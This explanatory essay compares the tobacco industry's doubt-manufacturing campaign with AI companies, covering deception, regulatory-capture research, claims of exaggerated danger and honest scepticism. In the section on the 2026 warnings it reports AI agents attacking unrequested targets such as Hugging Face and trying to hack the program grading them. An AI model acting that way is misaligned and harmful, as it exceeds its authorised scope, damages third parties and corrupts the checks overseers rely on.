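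The two halves of the companies' argument are not strictly contradictory, because people can suspect a danger that scientists have not yet proved. But the companies had spent money for decades to persuade smokers that the danger was doubtful, and they were now blaming the same smokers for not having been sure of it.

Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. The opinion found that they had falsely denied seven things or hidden the truth about them:

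- that smoking causes disease;
- that nicotine is addictive;
- that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep people addicted;
- that light and low-tar cigarettes are no safer than others;
- that they marketed to young people;
- that secondhand smoke causes disease;
- what their own documents and research showed on these subjects.

The government failed to prove one of its allegations, that the companies had deliberately refused to sell feasible, less hazardous cigarettes. Kessler imposed no orders on Liggett, the smallest of the companies, which had broken with the others in the 1990s by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and by helping the states' lawyers. *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006), a legal blog post, quotes the opinion's severe criticism of lawyers for their part in a "fifty-year history of deceiving smokers".

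The appeal judges upheld most of the ruling in 2009 but dismissed the claims against the two trade organisations, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Kessler recalled more than 4,000 findings of fact and "overwhelming evidence" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). The practical consequences were modest by comparison. An earlier appeal had stopped the government from taking the companies' past profits under this law, and Kessler refused to order them to pay for a national programme to help people quit. The companies did, however, have to publish corrections and stop using words such as "light". The corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, after years of further appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

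Other industries have since faced accusations of copying the campaign. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, calls it a playbook that others adopted. An honest company might also use several of the campaign's tactics, such as funding research or criticising a weak study, so a resemblance on one or two points proves little.

### The tactics

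1. **A common front:** rival companies agree on one public position and do not compete over safety.
2. **The open question:** they call the danger unproven and ask for more research, without saying what result would be enough.
3. **Research on something else:** they fund good science that mostly avoids the question of whether the product does harm.
4. **Industrial selection:** they fund researchers whose methods or theories already favour them.
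5. **Recruited sceptics:** they find, pay and publicise credible doubters, including expert witnesses.
6. **Lawyers in charge of science:** lawyers choose or veto research according to its effect on lawsuits and regulation.
7. **Withholding and selective sharing:** companies keep damaging results private and publish the harmless ones.
8. **Attacks on risk findings:** they publicise any supposed flaw in an unwelcome study, even when their own advisers think the study is right.
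9. **Independent-looking bodies:** they speak through institutes, coalitions and consultants whose funding is hard to see.
10. **A higher bar for proof:** they promote general standards of evidence that the findings against them cannot meet.
11. **Procedural delay:** they use political and administrative obstacles to slow an official assessment.
12. **Reassuring products:** they sell a version that seems safer, and worried customers keep buying.
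13. **Blaming the user:** they argue that customers knew the risk and chose to take it.

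## The view that AI companies are repeating the tobacco strategy

People who compare AI companies with tobacco companies usually start with incentives. A company loses money if the public thinks its product is dangerous, because customers may leave, governments may restrict the product and injured people may sue. Uncertainty about the danger delays these losses, which benefits the company whether or not anyone planned the delay. If the company also holds most of the data on the product, it has much control over how long the uncertainty lasts.

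A company can give outsiders a misleading picture of its model without anyone lying. Suppose its researchers run twenty equally good tests of a new model, and ten give worrying results. Those results could delay the release, so managers ask for a second look at each. Most AI tests have some weakness, and the second look finds a serious one in five of the ten. The company drops those five and publishes the other fifteen. The published results are all genuine, and the criticisms of the dropped tests were fair. But outsiders now see twice as many reassuring results as worrying ones, because nobody took a second look at the reassuring ones.

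Control of the data may matter more for AI than it did for cigarettes. Doll and Hill found their patients in London hospitals and needed nothing from a cigarette company. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but usually only the developer sees what happens in training, in unreleased models and in users' conversations. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI companies have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. The evidence on AI risk is also more ambiguous than the evidence on smoking was by the late 1950s, so a company that wanted to create doubt would have to invent less of it and could quote existing, sincere sceptics.

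An incentive to mislead is not evidence that anyone has misled. Car and drug makers also profit from their products and know more about them than outsiders do, but not all of them run campaigns to manufacture doubt. AI companies also have a commercial reason to find some dangers early, such as a model deleting customers' files, because these failures could put customers off. The argument from incentives is strongest for harms that affect people other than the customer or that appear years after the sale, as lung cancer did.

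Some critics who use this argument accuse AI companies of deliberate deception. Others describe a structural bias that requires no intent, and others warn only that companies could adopt the tobacco industry's methods. Evidence for the warning is much easier to find than evidence of deliberate deception, but writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two claims.

### Deliberate deception

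In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) writes that companies have often lied to sell products and that AI companies, too, are "knowingly" misleading the public. Guest supports this with the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies on ignored warnings. These cases make the accusation more plausible, but they are not evidence of what anyone at an AI company privately believes. Guest also quotes a 1987 passage about public myths of computing, including the belief that computers can be intelligent. A company that encourages this belief is overselling its product, which is a different kind of deception from denying a danger.

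An earlier example, Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023), accuses technology companies of infiltrating the universities that study AI, with little regard for scientists' warnings that AI could get out of control and end human life. It also predicts that executives and lobbyists will protect their investments by using research from experts with ties to the companies.

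Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* describes a more specific case from social media, in which a study of Facebook produced headlines suggesting that the platform's algorithm does not drive political polarisation. The researchers had warned against such a broad reading. According to the article, Meta, which owns Facebook, asked only whether the platform was the unambiguous driver of polarisation, which made years of other evidence look doubtful. The complaint is that Meta claimed more than the researchers did; it could fairly have cited a real result that favoured it. Meta also develops AI models, but the episode is weak evidence of how it or any other company treats research on their risks.

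To prove deliberate deception, critics would need internal papers like those Judge Kessler had, in which tobacco companies accepted what they denied in public. Lawsuits might produce them. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI and that Character.AI, a chatbot company, has settled. Courts have also refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A lawsuit or settlement doesn't prove that a company deceived anybody. But the tobacco companies' papers came out largely because opposing lawyers could demand them, and more AI cases may now get far enough for lawyers to do the same.

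### Bias without intent

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a conflict of interest that affects both researchers and executives. Their salaries, stock options, funding and reputations depend on AI development going ahead, which makes it hard for them to accept that their work may be unsafe or need outside control. Yampolskiy compares this with the denials of tobacco and oil companies. The comparison is loose because those companies knew better, as Yampolskiy says of the oil companies, while a researcher with a conflict of interest may be sincere. Yampolskiy calls the sceptics very smart and ethical people.

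One of Yampolskiy's examples shows how the pressure can work without any company giving an order. After researchers published a paper on how someone might deliberately design a malevolent AI, senior colleagues contacted them, worried about its effect on funding for AI research. The colleagues did not dispute the finding and may have had good reasons for their concern, but a young researcher who heard this a few times might well choose another subject.

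Other researchers have looked for the same bias in research funding. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues listed ways companies can skew findings, such as publishing their internal research selectively.

Yampolskiy's way of identifying biased sceptics is a weak point in the argument. Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but the consensus described is largely that of AI safety researchers. Yampolskiy also discounts the views of most other AI researchers, on the grounds that expertise in building AI is not expertise in its safety. That may be right, but it leaves no neutral body comparable to the Surgeon General's committee of 1964, and a sceptic could reply that safety researchers also have careers at stake. Yampolskiy partly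 concedes the problem by reserving "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and prefers "skepticism" for doubts about future systems much smarter than people, because nobody can test those systems yet and the evidence is weaker.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check somebody's work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher's gene hypothesis with a calculation that holds no matter who was paying Fisher. When nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, people are tempted to judge the argument by who funded it.

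### A warning about what could happen

In an early warning in 2018, Seth Baum, the director of a small research organisation that studies threats to civilisation, wrote that large companies could acquire a strong profit motive to play down the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, and avoid regulation. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* presents Baum's paper as part of an effort to bring lessons from other fields to AI. Baum did not accuse the sceptics of that time of running a campaign, and thought most of them were engaged in honest intellectual debate. But Baum expected such a campaign to work well, because superintelligence is inherently uncertain and there are many sceptics to quote.

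Baum's paper relies on a distinction between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. His warning would come true if companies began to find and pay academics who sincerely doubt that superintelligence is possible, and publicised their doubts to delay rules, as the tobacco companies did in Project Whitecoat.

In the same year, Baum's *October Newsletter* described a companion paper on what to do about misinformation on superintelligence. Psychologists have found that false beliefs are hard to correct once people hold them, so Baum put most weight on stopping misinformation before it spreads. This is risky because somebody has to decide which doubts count as misinformation while the evidence is still incomplete. In 1957, a strict judge might have counted Fisher's genetic hypothesis about smoking and lung cancer as misinformation.

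Bommasani and colleagues also treat tobacco as a warning, but they say explicitly that they are not suggesting that frontier AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They note that many US AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds that are supposed to trigger particular precautions. They write that "only time will bear out" whether the companies will live up to them.

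Bommasani and colleagues argue from the tobacco case that lawmakers write worse rules when a company knows more than the public about a product's risks and keeps its research private. The first US regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required one line on the packet warning that smoking may be hazardous to health. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. The weak federal rules also blocked states' attempts to do more. Bommasani and colleagues think stronger warnings could have changed how people smoked.

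Bommasani and colleagues recommend that AI companies disclose what they know about their models' risks and that independent experts check these disclosures. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because tobacco companies distorted the public's understanding even of published evidence. They also see a benefit for developers with good safety practices, since a verified record of those practices would reduce their risk from lawsuits. Developers with poor practices would face more risk.

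This case for disclosure holds even if every AI company is honest, since an honest company can misread its own tests. Stephen Casper and colleagues use the tobacco comparison to question demands that governments wait for more evidence before regulating AI.

Bommasani and colleagues' report also contains some of the best evidence against the accusation of deliberate deception. Its evidence that the risks have grown comes partly from the companies' own publications. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote in a system card that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The tobacco companies of the 1950s published nothing similar about cigarettes. Structural bias is still possible because OpenAI chose the tests and wrote the description.

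### Counting regulatory capture in the news

The most systematic study on this side of the debate is by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules or regulators to serve the industry they govern. From earlier research, news reports and more than ten months of weekly meetings, the team drew up 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories:

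- **Direct influence on policy** (four mechanisms), such as lobbying and political donations.
- **Conflicting involvement** (three), such as the revolving door, in which officials take jobs in the industry they regulated, or the reverse.
- **Market influence** (four), such as organising small companies to oppose a rule.
- **Elusion of law** (six), such as disregarding existing laws, misinterpreting them or retaliating against whistleblowers.
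- **Epistemic and discourse influence** (ten), such as funding research, promoting technology beyond the evidence and playing down harm.

Birhane and colleagues then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of capture, 79 in the researchers' articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

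The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the shared articles and 5% of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues say the researchers' collection was deliberately made up of articles about capture, so the Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage.

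Two team members read each article separately. They initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and had none in common in 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team narrowed that mechanism to explicit threats and removed the label. Discussion can correct such mistakes, but with so little initial agreement, another team could easily reach a total other than 249.

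At most 35 of the 249 instances, or 14%, involve the mechanism most directly relevant to the tobacco comparison, which is playing down danger. Birhane and colleagues call it "undermining risks/harms" and include disregarding, diminishing or hiding them. Their written results do not discuss this mechanism separately, but other figures set an upper limit. The ten most common mechanisms account for half of all instances, or about 125. The revolving door, with 10 instances, is not among them, so each of the ten must have at least 10. Even if playing down danger were the most common, the other nine would account for at least 90 of the 125, leaving at most 35. The true number must be lower because some of the other nine, such as lobbying, had more than 10.

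Elusion of law was the most frequent kind of capture outside the category of narratives and knowledge. Birhane and colleagues put disregard for existing laws at 17% and misinterpretation of them at 14%. These cases concern competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. They may be serious, but training a model on copyrighted books, for example, does not create doubt about whether the model is dangerous.

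The justifications in the articles also differ from the tobacco industry's. Birhane and colleagues found at least one in about half the articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%). Others were appeals to the national interest or competitiveness, or claims that lawmakers do not understand the technology. None of the 11 is a claim that harm is unproven, which was the tobacco industry's main message for forty years. The closest is the argument that governments should let the technology mature before regulating it. This would also delay action, but it does not require anyone to dispute a finding of risk.

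*Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary from the University of Edinburgh, one of the universities involved, compares AI companies' techniques with Big Tobacco's. The study supports the comparison when it comes to resisting regulation. But many industries lobby and hire former officials, and the tobacco companies differed by running a long campaign against the science on their own product. The study offers much less evidence about whether AI companies are doing that.

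The count of news reports by Birhane and colleagues does not show whether AI companies are repeating the tobacco strategy. Manufactured doubt is hard to find in news articles because it works best when reporters mistake it for ordinary disagreement. A similar count of American newspapers in 1955 would have found many scientists calling for more research, but little sign of who was paying some of them. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure the extent of capture, and that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms of capture changed any regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a conclusion that needs more support than a count of news reports can give.

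## The view that AI companies exaggerate danger rather than deny it

Some critics think the usual tobacco comparison is wrong because AI companies exaggerate danger rather than deny it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), which starts with the cigarette makers' meeting at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. The tobacco executives asked for more evidence of a harm that was already happening, whereas Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives draw attention to possible future harms, up to the end of civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, whose accidents can be catastrophic, has always played down its dangers.

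Critics suggest three reasons why a company might do this, and often run them together. But the three predict different conduct:

| Suggested motive | What the company gains | What it should then do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | A product that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to be worth buying | Issue warnings to customers and investors, and keep selling | Holding products back at real cost |
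| Distraction | Present harms get less attention | Keep its warnings distant and vague, and resist new rules | Publicising recent failures and asking for binding rules |
| Regulatory capture | Expensive rules keep out smaller rivals | Ask for detailed rules that it can afford | Asking for rules that mostly burden itself |

A company that wants to distract lawmakers would rather have no new law, while one that seeks regulatory capture needs a law, so evidence for one motive can be evidence against the other.

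A warning can be both profitable and accurate. A locksmith gains from talking about burglaries, but the burglaries may be real. A critic who alleges exaggeration has to show that a company describes the danger as greater than the evidence supports or than the company itself believes.

### What the companies said

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many academics also signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. The statement did not propose any law or safety measure, or commit its signatories to any action.

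The warnings of September 2026 were far more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

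Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the responses on the same day, 12 September. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

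By the end of September the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what it would contain:

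- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release or even the training of a model;
- evaluators working inside each frontier AI company;
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days;
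- limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

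*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. President Trump had already dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax.

### Danger as marketing

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings about AI "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. Nobody would accept that from Ford, and Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary businesses, which explain what their products do and promise not to cause catastrophes.

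The comparison to trucks leaves out why exaggerating danger might help AI companies. A warning that a truck may catch fire can only hurt sales, because the fire would burn the buyer. But an AI model that might one day escape human control endangers customers and non-customers about equally, and a customer who hears that a model is dangerously good at programming may take the warning as evidence of its skill.

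AI companies have made some sacrifices, whereas we would expect them to keep releasing products as fast as they could if their warnings were only marketing. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January and, VandeHei and Allen report, pushed back its release schedule. But Anthropic still went public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest offering ever. Two months earlier, Dave Karpf (2026) had remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering.

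ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a subtler kind of marketing, in which the companies present themselves as cautious leaders just when they need investors' money. This explanation is harder to test because delaying a model would itself be marketing. A delay of a few weeks might be worth the publicity, but a very expensive delay would be difficult to explain as marketing.

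Newport also argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. But someone who expects rivals to build dangerous AI anyway may sincerely think that a careful company at the front makes disaster less likely, which is roughly Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic exists.

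The third possibility explains how the companies could be sincere, but their plan may still be a bad one. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticises a version in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, to gain time to make it safe before others catch up. Vitalik says this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan to get there first, since in both cases the builders trust themselves with the power. Sincere fear and plain ambition can lead a company to do the same things, so we can infer little about what it believes from its decision to keep building.

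### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril's argument depends on a sequence of events. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 discussed AI risks but never mentioned the collapse of society. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the May statement and praised voluntary rules designed by American companies. Some months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

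The sequence fits a distraction campaign, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and officials may have added new dangers because the technology had changed. Von der Leyen may have wanted lighter rules to help European companies. Amodei thinks a moratorium made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. His failure to pause is therefore not a sign of hypocrisy, but executives who signed the call for a moratorium and kept developing AI may have been hypocritical.

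As a precedent for the motive, Kayser-Bril says that Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block a high-speed railway in California. That would be a reason to suspect Musk, but little reason to suspect Amodei or Hassabis. Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the tobacco memos and does not claim to have one. He jokes about a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, then says it is more likely that executives saw how well the story of extinction worked and kept telling it.

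Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, likewise complained to the Associated Press that talk of extinction in the warnings of 2026 was again drawing attention away from dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that help to kill people. ABC News also lists mass surveillance, uncontrolled hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres among the subjects the companies would rather avoid.

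Hacking does not belong on that list, at least for Anthropic. Amodei cited a hacking incident as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. A company trying to distract people from its failures probably wouldn't mention them. Distraction explains the May 2023 statement, which was vague and contained no demands, better than it explains the 2026 proposals, which would legally bind the companies. Shoker's point about warfare is harder to answer, because newspapers have limited space and a sincere warning about extinction can take the place of a report on military AI even if nobody intended it to.

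### Regulatory capture

The best-known person to make this accusation is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks said in July that calling Chinese open models the product of stolen technology would cripple the American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

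Sacks responded to the September calls by telling the companies to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would refuse them a suspension of antitrust law, which would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process that replaces liability for harmful products. In November Sacks added that the proposed rules impose fixed costs that only large companies can absorb.

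The point about costs is sound economics. Suppose that testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Whether start-ups would face this cost depends on who has to comply. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, so a start-up that adapts a small model for hospitals would presumably be exempt. But some safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anybody can download and alter. If lawmakers extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

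The antitrust objection also has force. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the companies' commercial advantage. But rivals who agree to slow down may also be agreeing not to compete. In 1953 the cigarette makers agreed not to compete over health, which suppressed safety claims. Amodei wants an agreement that raises safety standards, but outsiders could tell which kind of agreement the companies had made only if its terms were public.

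It is less clear that the waiting period would protect Anthropic. The rule would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might hold back the leader first while rivals catch up, whereas a rule that slowed everyone equally would help whoever is ahead. A government power to block training could also seriously harm Anthropic. Regulatory capture alone does not easily explain these proposals.

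Critics on both the left and the right are suspicious of the companies. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands, which could happen without anyone planning it.

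Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still thinks that all of the September proposals benefit Anthropic. Outside evaluators, for example, would work beside Anthropic's staff and might hope to join them at several times the pay, so they could grow too close to the company, as the accountants Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Karpf says bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Amodei has since moved some way towards this view, writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

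In September, Sacks proposed his own test, saying that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their warnings were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop". A company that makes a real sacrifice to slow down gives evidence of sincerity, but refusing doesn't prove insincerity, because the company may only fear that less careful rivals will overtake it. Anthropic has partly passed the test by delaying its next model and now waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones. That wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Anthropic wants the law to require, and the company can end the practice at any time.

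### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all three stories clearly false and gives three reasons.

The first is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. Alexander cites Hinton, Bengio and a large survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. He also lists people who left AI companies and then raised the alarm, some at great expense. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, risking $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions.

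These cases are good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. But an AI company could still promote Hinton's sincere fears for its own reasons, as the tobacco companies did with Fisher's doubts. Alexander's first point is therefore stronger evidence against a hoax than against opportunism.

Alexander's second reason is that the leaders who now give warnings gave them before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long recorded debate about superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

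Amodei has long believed in the danger, which is strong evidence that he is sincere and not making a recent sales pitch. But sincerity doesn't explain when a leader chooses to speak or which remedy he prefers. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. He may have honestly changed his mind, or he may have found the subject inconvenient. Either way, this quiet period is hard to explain if the warnings are marketing, because OpenAI was then raising billions of dollars and had strong reason to advertise. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had also mostly dismissed the danger up to then, which is odd if warnings of extinction are good for business.

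Last, Alexander says such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and events in 2026 support this to some extent. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, far more than the companies asked for. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability. If the companies issued their warnings to get friendly rules, they had got none from Congress by early December.

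But a strategy that failed can still have been deliberate. Berkowitz suggests a sensible reason for it. Voters were angry and legislators were eager to act, so publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. On this account, the companies tried to steer a demand for regulation that they had not created.

Sincere belief and commercial advantage can coexist, and Anthropic's strategy depends on it. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company's good safety practices attract talented staff and push rivals to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He also admits a tension, since this works best for the leading company, and leading also speeds up the whole field. A company in that position can sincerely come to believe that what is good for its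 business is good for safety. Proving that Amodei means what he says would not solve this problem, so it makes more sense to judge each proposal by what it would do.

### Warning of one danger while disputing another

A company could exaggerate distant dangers while manufacturing doubt about present ones by demanding stronger evidence for the present ones. For example, it might say that its next model could threaten civilisation, which nobody can yet test, but dismiss complaints that its current model gives harmful advice because the evidence is only anecdotal.

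Kayser-Bril comes close to describing a company that both denies and exaggerates danger when he notes that experts for Meta and YouTube told a court in 2026 that the evidence against their supposedly addictive products was too weak. But those products are social media, and Meta's chief executive has not led the warnings of extinction. One company's denials and another's warnings do not show that either company is doing both.

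Other evidence comes from comparing what companies say with what they lobby for. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen accused the industry of blocking regulation and then warning of cyberattacks. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, opposed a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. That position was defensible, but it fits poorly with the capture theory, under which the company should have welcomed the bill.

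To show that a company exaggerates future dangers while playing down present harms, critics would have to compare how it treats the two over several years. They could check whether it backs bills on future catastrophes but fights bills on discrimination or fraud, even when the costs of complying are similar. They could also check whether its warnings intensify when lawmakers are about to vote on present harms, and whether it asks for much stronger proof of harms it could have to pay for. Its lobbying and publicity would be more telling than its statements in court, where any defendant disputes the evidence. The strongest evidence would be internal papers in which staff planned to use one danger to draw attention from another. A company that published its present failures and supported rules on them would be evidence against the theory.

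Accusing AI companies of exaggerating danger can itself be a way of manufacturing doubt. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) writes that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been promoting the claim that safety concerns are a "psyop". He concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI. If he is right, one part of the industry is casting doubt on the other part's risk findings, which is closer to what the tobacco companies did than anything in Amodei's essays.

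## The view that doubt about AI risk is honest

Both accusations treat doubt about AI as serving a company's interests. A third view is that experts disagree because the question is hard, and would still disagree if no company had money at stake. Some people who hold this view doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Others accept that AI is dangerous in some ways but doubt that the evidence justifies a particular law.

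### No past data

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case for doubt in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They wrote that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI is "not meaningful" because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

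A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Humans have never lost control over AI, so we have no similar record to check whether one expert's estimate of 1% is more accurate than another's 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not commit to policies based on such estimates.

The argument doesn't support the view that the risk is negligible, because nobody can calibrate an estimate of 0.1% either. It also applies less well to the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, since researchers can measure, for example, how often agents break rules in a test or how fast their hacking skills improve.

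In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to change society slowly, perhaps over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word allows for enormous change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

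The essay calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. It calls a risk speculative if the true risk may turn out to be zero and further research could tell us whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and the 2% reflected only the limits of the measurements. Later observations settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that have not happened yet.

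It puts misalignment in this class on the grounds that nobody would hand important decisions to an untested system. An AI that took its orders too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail at a minor job long before anyone trusted it with a major one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among other things, it rejects the idea that we can label a risk speculative and then give it low priority. That seems logically right, since the astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they waited for better measurements. But the original essay's distinction is still useful, because it implies that research could settle part of the dispute.

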